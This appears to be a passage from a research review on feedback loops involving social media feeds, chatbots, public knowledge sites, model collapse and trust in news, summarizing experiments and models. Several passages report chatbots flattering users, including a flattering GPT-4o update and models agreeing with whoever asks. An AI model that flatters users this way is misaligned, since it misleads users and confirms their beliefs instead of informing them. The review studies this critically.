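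If the same relationship holds in the other direction, people react less to each like-minded post as more such posts fill their feed, which would weaken the loop as it runs. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues tested only the effect of reducing like-minded posts, and they warn that an increase might not have the opposite effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Removing an algorithm is a fair test of its influence only if that influence ends once the algorithm is gone. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on X, which in 2023 let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. They randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the trial switched the algorithm on for some participants and off for others.

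Switching on the ranked feed changed political opinions. People who moved to it from the chronological feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Across all the questions on policy and current events, their answers shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect.

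The likely reason is that users who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it introduced. The ranked feed showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many from news organisations. People who moved to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained, or would have contained, 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

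This second feedback loop doesn't require retraining. The ranking affects whom people follow, and the accounts they follow affect every later feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this loop helps explain why the Meta trial with chronological feeds found no effect, since those users also kept their friends and pages.

The explanation is plausible, but the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may have reacted differently for reasons the study could not measure. They were somewhat older and more educated than the rest, though adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast between the groups. The data on followed accounts come from fewer than half of the participants.

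The study also gives no support to a loop of growing hostility, since affective polarization did not change. Opinions moved towards one side, apparently mostly among Republicans and independents, as one would expect from a feed that promotes more conservative content. A feed that promoted both sides equally might have had a different result.

Ranking can affect hostility when researchers target it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues changed how X users felt about the other party by moving hostile political posts up or down in their feeds. This suggests that even a short trial can shift those feelings.

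### What a short trial on individuals can miss

The Meta and X trials measured only how a person's feed affected that person's attitudes. Any change in attitudes had almost no chance to influence feeds in turn. In the like-minded trial, only about one in 20,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users received the treatment, and the ranking model kept learning from everyone else.

If a platform rewards anger, politicians and publishers may also learn to write angrier posts, which would make everyone's feed angrier, including the feeds of people who never react to such posts. Changing the feeds of a few thousand readers gives writers no reason to change their style. The treated users' friends also kept their old feeds and went on posting and arguing as before. Partly for these reasons, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, expect changes to ranking to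 have larger effects if a whole platform adopts them.

A three-month trial also cannot show whether small effects would build up over years or fade. Nyhan and colleagues could detect effects on affective polarization of about 0.02 standard deviations, so they would probably have missed it if a more like-minded feed had a true effect of 0.01 every three months. If these small effects accumulated and never faded, they would add up to 0.4 standard deviations in ten years, which would be a large social change. If half of the accumulated effect faded every three months, the total would never exceed 0.02.

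So the null results do not rule out a slow loop, or one that runs through writers and networks, but they are no evidence that either exists. Anyone could defend a claim of harm by saying that the trial was too short or too small, even if the harm were imaginary. Wider effects could also be balancing. For example, if a whole platform showed less like-minded content, some users might look for it elsewhere.

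Affective polarization in the United States was rising decades before Facebook existed, and it has not risen in every country where social media became popular. A feedback loop could still have added to the US rise, but the rise alone is not evidence of one.

The null results are evidence against a loop that depends on like-minded posts changing people's attitudes. If seeing more of these posts barely changes a person's attitudes, the loop's gain is near zero, at least over a few months. A loop in which writers respond to clicks doesn't depend on that effect, so it would need separate evidence, such as a record of what the same accounts posted before and after a platform changed what it rewards. Researchers could also randomise whole groups of friends, or follow new users for years from the day they join.

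### What carries over to chatbots

Exposure bias works almost the same way in AI models trained on users' reactions as it does in recommender systems. The company learns only about answers its model gave, just as a feed's operator learns only about posts the feed showed. If the model never disagrees with people about their family quarrels, the ratings contain no evidence of how users would have received an honest answer. The developer can apply a similar remedy by deliberately collecting reactions to answers the current model would seldom give.

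The most active users have disproportionate influence on chatbots, as they do on recommender systems. In the news experiment, people with extreme views affected the list more because they liked and shared more. Similarly, a reward based on hearts mostly reflects the preferences of the few users who give Meta's chatbot hearts.

Researchers testing chatbots should also expect effects that outlast their cause. A user who stops using a flattering chatbot keeps the opinion it confirmed, and perhaps the habit of asking a machine first. Removing flattery for experienced users may therefore have a smaller measured effect than introducing it to new users. A study that reports only the effect of removal could understate the influence of flattery, just as switching off a feed can understate the influence of the feed.

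The differences are large enough that neither the alarming simulations nor the reassuring trials transfer directly.

A feed selects from what people have already made, so it can confirm a belief only if somebody has posted something that supports it. A chatbot generates the confirmation on request, even for a belief that nobody else holds, and can include details from the user's own life. It also gives one answer, where the news site offered ten stories with political labels. Unlike a feed, a chatbot can also generate a correction that is just as specific.

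Most chatbot users share one model or a few, while social media feeds are ranked differently for each person. When a shared model is trained on ratings from left-wing and right-wing people, their political preferences may partly cancel out, but their preference for being agreed with does not, because the model can satisfy it by agreeing with whoever is asking. The same model can then give opposite answers to people with opposite views without any personalized training. Sharing a model also means that a bad update reaches everyone at once, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did, and that the developer can remove it for everyone with a single rollback.

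Conversations with chatbots are private, so they lack much of what could make a social media loop grow. No writer competes for clicks, no post goes viral, and no crowd rewards the user for a more extreme opinion. There are also no strangers to reply that a claim is false. Researchers can collect public social media posts without a platform's help, and Gauthier and colleagues recorded X feeds with a browser extension. Chats are harder to study because they are not public and because people say things in them that they would not show to a researcher.

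## Public knowledge and training data: testing for a loop and interrupting it

A programmer who solves a problem in a private chat with an AI model leaves no public record for the next person with the same problem. A few years ago, they might have asked on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where anyone could later find the answer. If many people switch, both people and AI models have less new human knowledge to draw on. People may then rely on models more or less, depending on whether the public sites or the models get worse by more.

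Good evidence shows that people ask fewer questions on public sites and visit them less, but the evidence that they contribute less as a result is more limited. Researchers have tested what happens to models trained on their own output, but they have only theorized about how people would respond to worse answers.

### Which questions disappeared from Stack Overflow

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues tracked more than two million Stack Overflow questions, from two years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to three years after. By the end, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below the level projected from the earlier trend.

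Other changes since 2022 could explain part of that gap. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a stronger comparison from a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, questions on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT.

To find out which questions people had stopped asking, Han, Kim and colleagues took a random sample of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python and used an AI model to sort them by difficulty. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that assumes the number of Python questions also fell by 80%.

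| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later | Implied change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | −96% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | −87% |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% | −28% |

Difficult questions make up a growing share of all questions, but people probably ask fewer of them than before, though the fall is much smaller than for easier questions. The paper's description of difficult questions as becoming more common is therefore true only of their share.

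The sample size makes the sorting look more reliable than it is. The team checked the AI model only against the 124 of 324 test questions on which all four human annotators agreed, so the model's accuracy on borderline questions is unknown. A second measure, the complexity of the code people posted, moved in the same direction but ended only 4.9% above its earlier trend.

After ChatGPT's release, the topics that had drawn the most questions lost share, and the rarest topics gained it. Popular topics often lose share over time anyway, so the team repeated the analysis for 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift. Easy questions declined mostly in the popular topics, where models had the most text to learn from.

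Those are also the topics where a new question is most likely to repeat an old one, so an 80% fall in questions does not mean an 80% fall in new knowledge. The larger loss may come later. Many beginners join such a site by asking easy questions, and those who never do so may never go on to answer harder ones.

### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

Google's AI Overviews, which place an AI-written answer above the search results, offer a cleaner test because Google introduced them in different countries at different times. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions. AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not reach Germany until 2025.

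Average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English articles and 10.8% for the German ones from the months before May 2024 to the rest of that year. The difference implies that AI Overviews reduced English search visits by about 5.5%. A similar comparison with French articles gave 4.8%. Most of the drop in English visits therefore had other causes, possibly including seasonal changes.

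The two estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month, or roughly 1% of Wikipedia's page views in all languages, although a lost visit can also mean lost clicks on further articles. The effect on people who saw an AI Overview was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed the summaries for only some searches. Google disputes the referral metric, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

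Data on individual searches show the same pattern. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that in March 2025, the odds that a searcher clicked on a result were roughly half as high when an AI Overview appeared. The gap was somewhat smaller for longer queries. Searches that trigger a summary may differ from those that don't, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users that also found fewer clicks.

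The step from fewer readers to fewer editors is the least certain one between AI use and a smaller pool of public knowledge. Earlier research suggests that a larger audience encourages people to write for Wikipedia, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not measure editing. They cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues of recently created, popular articles. The articles most similar to ChatGPT's output lost more readers after its release than the others did. The evidence that they also lost edits was weaker.

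### Lost knowledge or private knowledge?

People who no longer post on Stack Overflow may be reasoning just as hard somewhere else. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same decline would appear if programmers had moved their discussions to private chats and company wikis. Some activity may also have moved to other public sites. Reddit had no comparable decline after ChatGPT's release, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study in which Reddit comments increased after exposure to AI Overviews.

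Reasoning in private chats is still lost to the public, but AI companies can train on it, as OpenAI does unless users opt out. A move to private chats could therefore make public sites worse and chatbots better. Both changes would give people more reason to use a chatbot, so this version of the loop would be reinforcing even though no knowledge had disappeared.

Counting posts on one site cannot separate these possibilities. Kallel and El Louadi propose following teams that receive AI assistants at different times. They would measure the teams' public contributions and, through agreements with companies, their private ones. They would count people who stop contributing separately from those who contribute less, since they expect departures to matter more for a collapse.

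### When models learn from their own output

If people publish less while the volume of published AI text grows, that text will make up a larger share of later models' training data. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse, losing rare content first. They called this model collapse.

A model trained on a limited sample of another model's text can lose a rare word or fact. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) compares this to rolling a die. A fair die has a 16% chance of never landing on 2 in ten rolls. If that happens, a new die weighted to match those rolls will never land on 2, and neither will any later die based on it.

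Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) later found that models avoid collapse if developers add model output to the original human data instead of replacing that data. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) confirms this with a simple word-prediction model, first trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then retrained 12 times. The table shows how many of the rare words in the first training text were still in the last.

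| Training text in each round | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% |
| All past text, including the original | 100% |

An archive is less useful once the facts change. Le also trained a small language model on sentences about 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities, and moved some of them between rounds. Each new model continued from the previous one, and 30% of its training text was fresh. When 40% of the people moved in each round, the models gave an outdated city for 21% of them, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on fresh text. Old human text would contain the outdated cities too, so preventing this error requires people to keep reporting current facts.

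### When models retrieve their own output

A chatbot can also reuse its own output without retraining, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Druck and Smith, of the company Graphite Growth, simulated this with models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked a question such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" ten times, giving the model the same web pages each time. They then had the model expand one of its answers into an article, added the article to those pages, and asked again.

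The ten answers named different streamers at first, but after five rounds all ten named the same ones. Of 1,528 such simulations on 1,019 questions, 79.6% ended with essentially one answer. The streamers named at the end differed from run to run, so the process was not simply finding the best ones.

A single article by the model was often enough to make the answers more alike. In one version, about 3% of questions that asked for a list of names had identical lists at the start. This rose to 23% when the model's own article replaced one of the five to ten sources, and only to 29% when every source was replaced.

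In the first round that included one of their own articles, the models cited it 39% of the time, compared with 9% for other AI-written pages and 7% for human-written ones. The gap narrowed but remained when the comparison included only pages that GPT-5.2 rated highly for relevance, organisation and directness. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the models favoured their own style or their own conclusions.

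The experiments probably exaggerate the speed of any real-world narrowing, because no new human pages appeared while the model's articles accumulated. They also measured variety rather than accuracy, and agreement is no problem when a question has one right answer. But AI-written sources are already common. An AI detector flagged 43% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for the study's questions in June 2026, up from 39% in January. It is unknown how many of those pages repeat ChatGPT's own answers.

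### Would people give up on learning or return to it?

Two mathematical models from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how people respond when public knowledge gets worse.

The more pessimistic model comes from Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In it, a doctor needs both general knowledge of disease and knowledge of the particular patient, and knowing the patient is useless without the general knowledge. Working through a hard case teaches the doctor about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. If an AI supplies the advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to make that effort, so the profession learns less. With less general knowledge, effort brings a smaller reward, so the next generation of doctors makes even less effort.

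General knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ·I·e) + Σ²

Here X is the precision of general knowledge, e is each person's effort, I is the size of the group that shares what it learns, λ is how much effort adds to general knowledge, and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

This process becomes a trap only if the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%, is above 4. When knowledge is scarce and effort just replaces what becomes obsolete, halving the knowledge lowers the reward for effort by about 29%, while maintaining what remains takes a quarter of the earlier effort. If the elasticity is 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. If it is 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, and knowledge keeps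 shrinking.

Above an elasticity of 4, a society can settle at a high level of knowledge or at none, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the society can only settle at none. Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but there is no tipping point. In both cases, under a further technical condition, people are best off with AI of limited accuracy. The paper therefore suggests suspending AI advice until knowledge recovers, then capping the AI's accuracy.

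The AI's accuracy is fixed in these equations. The reinforcing loop runs between people's knowledge and their effort; AI reduces that effort but is not part of the loop. Kallel and El Louadi call worsening AI advice the model's most distinctive prediction, but the equations do not contain it.

Their strongest objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward. Requiring a value above 4 is demanding, since a 10% cut in the reward would have to reduce effort by more than a third. They argue that licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine answers well. However, they propose to measure how effort responds to AI accuracy rather than to reward, so the result could not be compared directly with the threshold of 4.

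They also object that the model leaves out general knowledge created by AI, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. The original paper partly addresses this in an extension where AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period. The total amount of general knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it.

Their other objections are that the model leaves out new skills that arise from working with AI, that earlier alarms about writing and calculators proved wrong, and that no company wants to make its own product less accurate. The earlier alarms are weak evidence because, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, writing stores the results of reasoning while AI can do the reasoning. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the model leaves out overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its results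 on stability.

Le treats the same problem as free riding, using Rogers' paradox, an idea from the study of cultural evolution. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and finding it out takes effort worth 0.3 points, while asking an AI model takes none. If the model is right 90% of the time, asking yields 0.9 points on average and finding out yields 0.7, so more people ask. But the people who ask also write down its answers, and the next model is trained on them after some of the facts have changed. Accuracy falls until it reaches 70%, when both choices yield 0.7 points and everyone is as well off as if the model did not exist.

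If 5% of facts change between models and copying is otherwise perfect, about 12% of the training text must come from people who found out the facts for themselves. If models write 60% of the text directly, 31% of people must find out the facts for themselves, because people write only the other 40%.

This is a balancing loop, because people would go back to finding things out for themselves if accuracy fell below 70%. The two models differ because Le keeps the effort of finding something out fixed at 0.3 however little other people know, while Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar make effort less rewarding as shared knowledge shrinks. Le's assumption seems to fit tasks like checking a shop's opening hours, while theirs seems to fit tasks like diagnosing a rare disease. Le's loop also works only if people notice that answers have got worse. Neither model has been tested on real users.

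In Le's model, people can escape the paradox if checking reduces their payoff only slightly. When checking an answer subtracts 0.05 and users find out for themselves only if the answer is wrong, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. Some people also gain without checking if finding out for themselves would reduce their payoff more than it would reduce other people's.

### Keeping up the supply of human knowledge

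**Keeping and marking human-written data** weakens the link from AI output to the next model. Developers can keep their existing archives at little cost, and experiments on model collapse support doing so. Marking new text is harder, because detectors miss some AI writing and people edit AI drafts. A poor filter can do more harm than none. When Le kept only the sentences that a model of human text rated most likely, 2% of the rare words survived, compared with 20% with no filter. Such filters favour ordinary text, so they discard the rare knowledge that the archive is meant to protect.

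**Limiting self-authored sources in retrieval** weakens the link from a model's published answers to its later ones. Answers did not collapse in Druck and Smith's control runs, which added no self-authored pages. This result supports limiting such pages but not any particular method, because the study tested no filters. A filter would have to be very good, because one missed article can be enough to cause collapse. It would also miss an article whose human writer took the list of streamers from ChatGPT but wrote the text unaided. Requiring varied sources might catch some of these cases, if varied sources still exist.

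**Paying or crediting contributors** is meant to keep people contributing when fewer readers visit. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, already charges companies such as Google and Meta for using its articles and slows down some automated copying, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). The money can pay for servers and staff, but volunteers write the articles, and there is no evidence yet that the payments lead to more editing. Wikipedia's traffic fell even though AI summaries cite it more than almost any other site. The number of questions on Stack Overflow also kept falling after its 2024 partnership with OpenAI, although it might have fallen faster without the partnership.

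**Publishing solved questions** would restore the flow of private solutions into public knowledge. For example, after helping to fix a software bug, a chatbot could offer to turn the solution into a public post. The support for this is theoretical. In the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, sharing knowledge more widely always makes people better off and makes collapse less likely, but with steeply diminishing returns. In very large groups, each tenfold increase in size raises the AI accuracy that society can tolerate by only a fixed amount.

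It may also matter whether people get shared knowledge from one general AI system or from several specialized ones. In a separate model of AI systems that combine people's beliefs, Acemoglu and colleagues show that systems trained on a single topic reliably improve learning, while replacing them with one general system worsens learning about at least one topic.

Publishing chatbot answers unchanged could make retrieval collapse worse, because each post would be another source the chatbot wrote itself. A useful post would need to add something the model did not already have, such as the error message, the fixes that failed, and the user's confirmation that the last one worked. A site could test the idea by offering the publishing button to a random half of its users and counting how many posts solve a problem that no earlier page had solved.

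## Trust in news and evidence: testing for a loop and interrupting it

News sites could lose readers to AI answers, as Wikipedia has, or because people stop believing what they publish. The suspected trust loop has four links. Fake or mistaken content makes people trust every source less, including accurate ones. People who distrust the news ask a chatbot instead, or listen only to their own political side. Newsrooms that check facts then lose readers and income. Errors therefore go uncorrected for longer, and trust falls again.

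Experiments support a weak version of the first link. The best test of the next two links took place at a German newspaper, where readers who became more worried about AI fakes read the paper more.

### Three kinds of lost trust

A fall in trust is an improvement if people believe fewer false items, but it does harm if they believe fewer true items or get worse at telling the two apart. Researchers can't separate these changes with a survey question about "trust in news", but they can with signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception.

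Suppose people see 100 true and 100 false news items and say which ones they believe. The counts below are invented.

| | True items believed | False items believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 | 50 | 0.84 |
| General suspicion | 50 | 20 | 0.84 |
| Better discrimination | 80 | 20 | 1.68 |
| Worse discrimination | 60 | 50 | 0.25 |

The last column measures discrimination:

d′ = z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed)

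Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, and 20% becomes −0.84. If d′ is 0, people believe true and false items equally often.

General suspicion reduces belief in fakes from 50 to 20 percent, so the warning would look successful in a study that showed people only fakes. But belief in true items also falls by 30 percentage points, and d′ stays the same. The harm is greater where most items are true. In a feed with 950 true items and 50 false ones, people without the warning would make 215 mistakes, and suspicious people would make 485.

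### Do warnings about AI make people doubt real news?

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 897 Canadians in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake report that a court had convicted Vladimir Putin of war crimes. A second group watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then judged eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made.

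The odds that a participant called an item fake were 16% higher after the disinformation video than with no video. If people would otherwise call half the items fake, that is a rise of about four percentage points. The rise affected true and false items alike, and participants' ability to tell them apart (d′) was almost the same in the two groups (0.14 and 0.12). This looks like mild general suspicion.

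The result is fragile because the calculation treats each person's eight answers as independent. When Tulin and colleagues gave each person a single suspicion score instead, the groups did not differ significantly. Participants were also close to guessing from the start, so their discrimination had little room to fall.

*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, the researchers randomly gave 17,199 of its readers one of two picture quizzes. One asked which pictures AI had generated, and readers got 28% of the answers right. The other asked where the pictures were taken, and readers got 88% right.

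The AI quiz raised readers' concern about disinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, but lowered their trust in news outlets and social media platforms by only about 0.05. Trust in the newspaper itself fell by about 0.02 points from an average of 2.9 out of 3. Evidently, people can become much more worried about fakes and still trust the news almost as much as before. In a follow-up survey of 1,683 people a year later, the effect on concern had disappeared.

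Talk about fakes may also affect trust more than the fakes themselves do, because a convincing fake can mislead readers without making them suspicious. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that readers generally trusted AI-written articles about as much as human-written ones. Warnings, however, can make readers suspicious of fakes they have never seen.

### The liar's dividend

When people know that fakes are common, someone with something to hide can benefit from calling genuine evidence fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a recording of him, but investigators found it to be authentic. He seems to have convinced few people. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), the public reacted to his tweet with even less trust than to a tweet containing an actual deepfake.

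Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by calling real scandals fake. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 US adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving a former politician, and some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. After a written report, the reply raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations if it stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and by 0.21 if it blamed political opponents. In the first experiment, the reply cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to about 33%. After a video, the reply had no clear effect in three of four tests.

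For politicians facing a scandal, calling the story fake worked better than apologizing or staying silent. Schiff and colleagues describe it as at least as effective as a plain denial. Politicians used plain denials long before deepfakes existed, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on people's awareness of fakes.

People may have become more willing to doubt video since then. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of a US state politician slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale.

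That gap probably overstates the dividend, because no group saw the politician stay silent and the apology may have lowered ratings by confirming that the politician was drunk. Greater suspicion of the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gap.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that falsely claiming a recording is fake may be useful at the International Criminal Court even if the judges reject the claim. Prosecutors may still have to spend time proving that the recording is real.

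For the liar's dividend to be part of a loop, it would also have to lower trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues generally found no such effect. Grohmann and colleagues found none either, though their sample was too small to detect a slight one. A slower route is possible because fact-checks can eliminate the liar's gain. If newsrooms lose the staff to do them, false denials would benefit liars more.

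### What surveys and traffic show

In 2026, 37% of people across 48 markets said they trusted most news most of the time, according to a survey of almost 100,000 people by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute. This was the lowest figure since the survey series began in 2015, and trust fell from the year before in 29 of the markets. Over the same year, the share of people using AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10%, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

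The two trends fit the loop, but they also fit many other explanations. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, so chatbots are unlikely to have taken much of the audience yet. Press Gazette (2026) reports that chatbot use for news did not rise in the UK or the US. In a bigger change over the same period, social media and video networks overtook both television and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way to get news (Reuters Institute, 2026, main report). That shift could lower trust and publishers' income even without AI.

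Publishers also fear that readers will stop at the chatbot's answer. Across 27 markets, 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten of those users say they always or often click through. People may misreport their own clicking, so publishers' server records would be better evidence.

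Wikipedia's loss of search visits is a poor guide to what news sites lose, because Google turns AI Overviews off for some news searches, especially about breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead. Explainers and background articles are more likely to lose visits. A newspaper could estimate its own loss by comparing how search visits changed after the summaries arrived for articles whose usual search terms trigger a summary and for similar articles whose terms do not.

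### Does distrust send people to chatbots?

The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of journalism led people to AI, because chatbot use should then be highest among people who have given up on the news. Younger people also use chatbots for news more, with 17% of the youngest group doing so and 5% of the oldest. Use is also higher on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%), partly because people with strong political views tend to be more interested in news.

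Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. People may use chatbots because they trust them, or they may come to trust them through use, perhaps partly because of the flattery discussed earlier.

Distrust may have more effect on what people ask chatbots. A third of people who use them for news ask whether a source is reliable, and this use ranks higher in countries with low trust in news, such as Hungary and Romania. A chatbot that judges sources well might send these readers back to good reporting, which would weaken the loop.

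The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment comes closest to a causal test, because it randomly assigned readers to quizzes that affected their concern differently, and the newspaper could track what many of them did next. In the first three days, readers who had taken the AI quiz made about 2.5% more visits to the newspaper's pages than readers who had taken the other quiz. After five months, the share who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher, so roughly a third fewer had cancelled. Campante and colleagues estimate that this would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

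They explain the result with a simple model. Fakes make every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can limit the damage better than its rivals. Readers may therefore want it more even though they trust it slightly less. In that case, distrust raises readership, whereas a reinforcing loop would require distrust to lower it, so the loop is balancing.

This may hold only for newspapers that people already trust. About 94% of the participants were subscribers, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their habits. The experiment has little bearing on people who read no newspaper. It also did not measure whether the worried readers asked chatbots more questions. Researchers could find out by recording trust, chatbot use and news reading every few months in the same group of people, including some who start with low trust.

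### Signing genuine recordings

Provenance marking attaches a signed record of origin to a photo, video or sound file. This protects marked files but makes unmarked ones easier to deny.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 recordings are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes without flagging any genuine recordings. If nobody signs recordings, 730 pass the detector and 700 of them, or 96%, are genuine. If 90% of the genuine recordings are signed, only 100 unsigned recordings pass, and 70% of them are genuine. This example follows a model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which gives almost the same figure, 69%. A bystander who films a crime on a phone too old to sign recordings would then be easier to dismiss than today.

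Signatures also have to stay attached until the content reaches viewers. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI-generated content with standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads and often removed the signals. If they also removed signatures from camera footage, posts of real events would look unsigned.

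Since August 2026, EU law has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on their systems' output, with four extra months for systems already on the market. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to disclose their deepfakes. These rules identify fakes but do not certify genuine recordings. YouTube certifies some of them by putting a "Captured with a camera" notice on videos whose signed data confirm it.

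### Labels on AI content

Labelling only some posts can mislead readers, because they find the unlabelled ones more credible. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Partial labelling is currently normal. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in a sample of posts on sensitive topics such as elections and public health. The other two-thirds may have gained credibility from the labels around them.

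A label tells readers how an image was made, but many take it as a judgement on whether the claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 1,354 people in the US and the EU judged 24 social media posts, each pairing a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. People were slightly better at spotting false claims with AI images when the images were labelled, recognising 84.9% of them as false, compared with 82.1% without labels.

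They also believed fewer true claims with AI images and more false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, d′, which measures how well people tell true claims from false ones, was slightly lower with labels (0.41) than without (0.47). The difference is barely significant, but it suggests that the labels slightly weakened the ability they were meant to improve.

Labels also don't reliably make a message less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Policy messages changed participants' views by almost 10 points whether or not a label named AI as the author, and most participants believed the labels.

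A label that warns of possible deception may do better. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research by Wittenberg and colleagues in which both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels about harm were better suited to discouraging sharing. Such a label requires someone to judge the claim, which is slower than detecting an AI image.

News publishers that disclose their use of AI risk losing readers' trust in accurate articles. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) found that a detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust but a single line did not, and that both led readers to check sources more often. With only 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the single line. A brief notice with a link to the details seems a sensible starting point.

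### Source links and lessons in spotting fakes

Source links in chatbot answers could keep some readers in contact with original reporting. In the Reuters Institute survey, people who clicked through from chatbots were more likely than those coming from search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. But links are useful only if the pages they lead to have been checked, and Druck and Smith found that many of the pages ChatGPT cites appear to be AI-written. A reader who follows a link may therefore find another AI-written summary. Links may also make an answer more convincing to people who never open them. Developers could test this by randomly adding links to some correct and some incorrect answers and recording how often readers believe each answer.

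Lessons in spotting fakes can work, but the benefit may not last. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons in a study of 1,200 people in the United States. The most effective lesson showed typical errors in AI images. People who took it correctly identified 74% of fake images, compared with 61% for those who had no lesson. Two weeks later, the groups no longer differed significantly. Geissler and colleagues also conclude that the lessons maintained trust in real images, but their tests for this were inconclusive.

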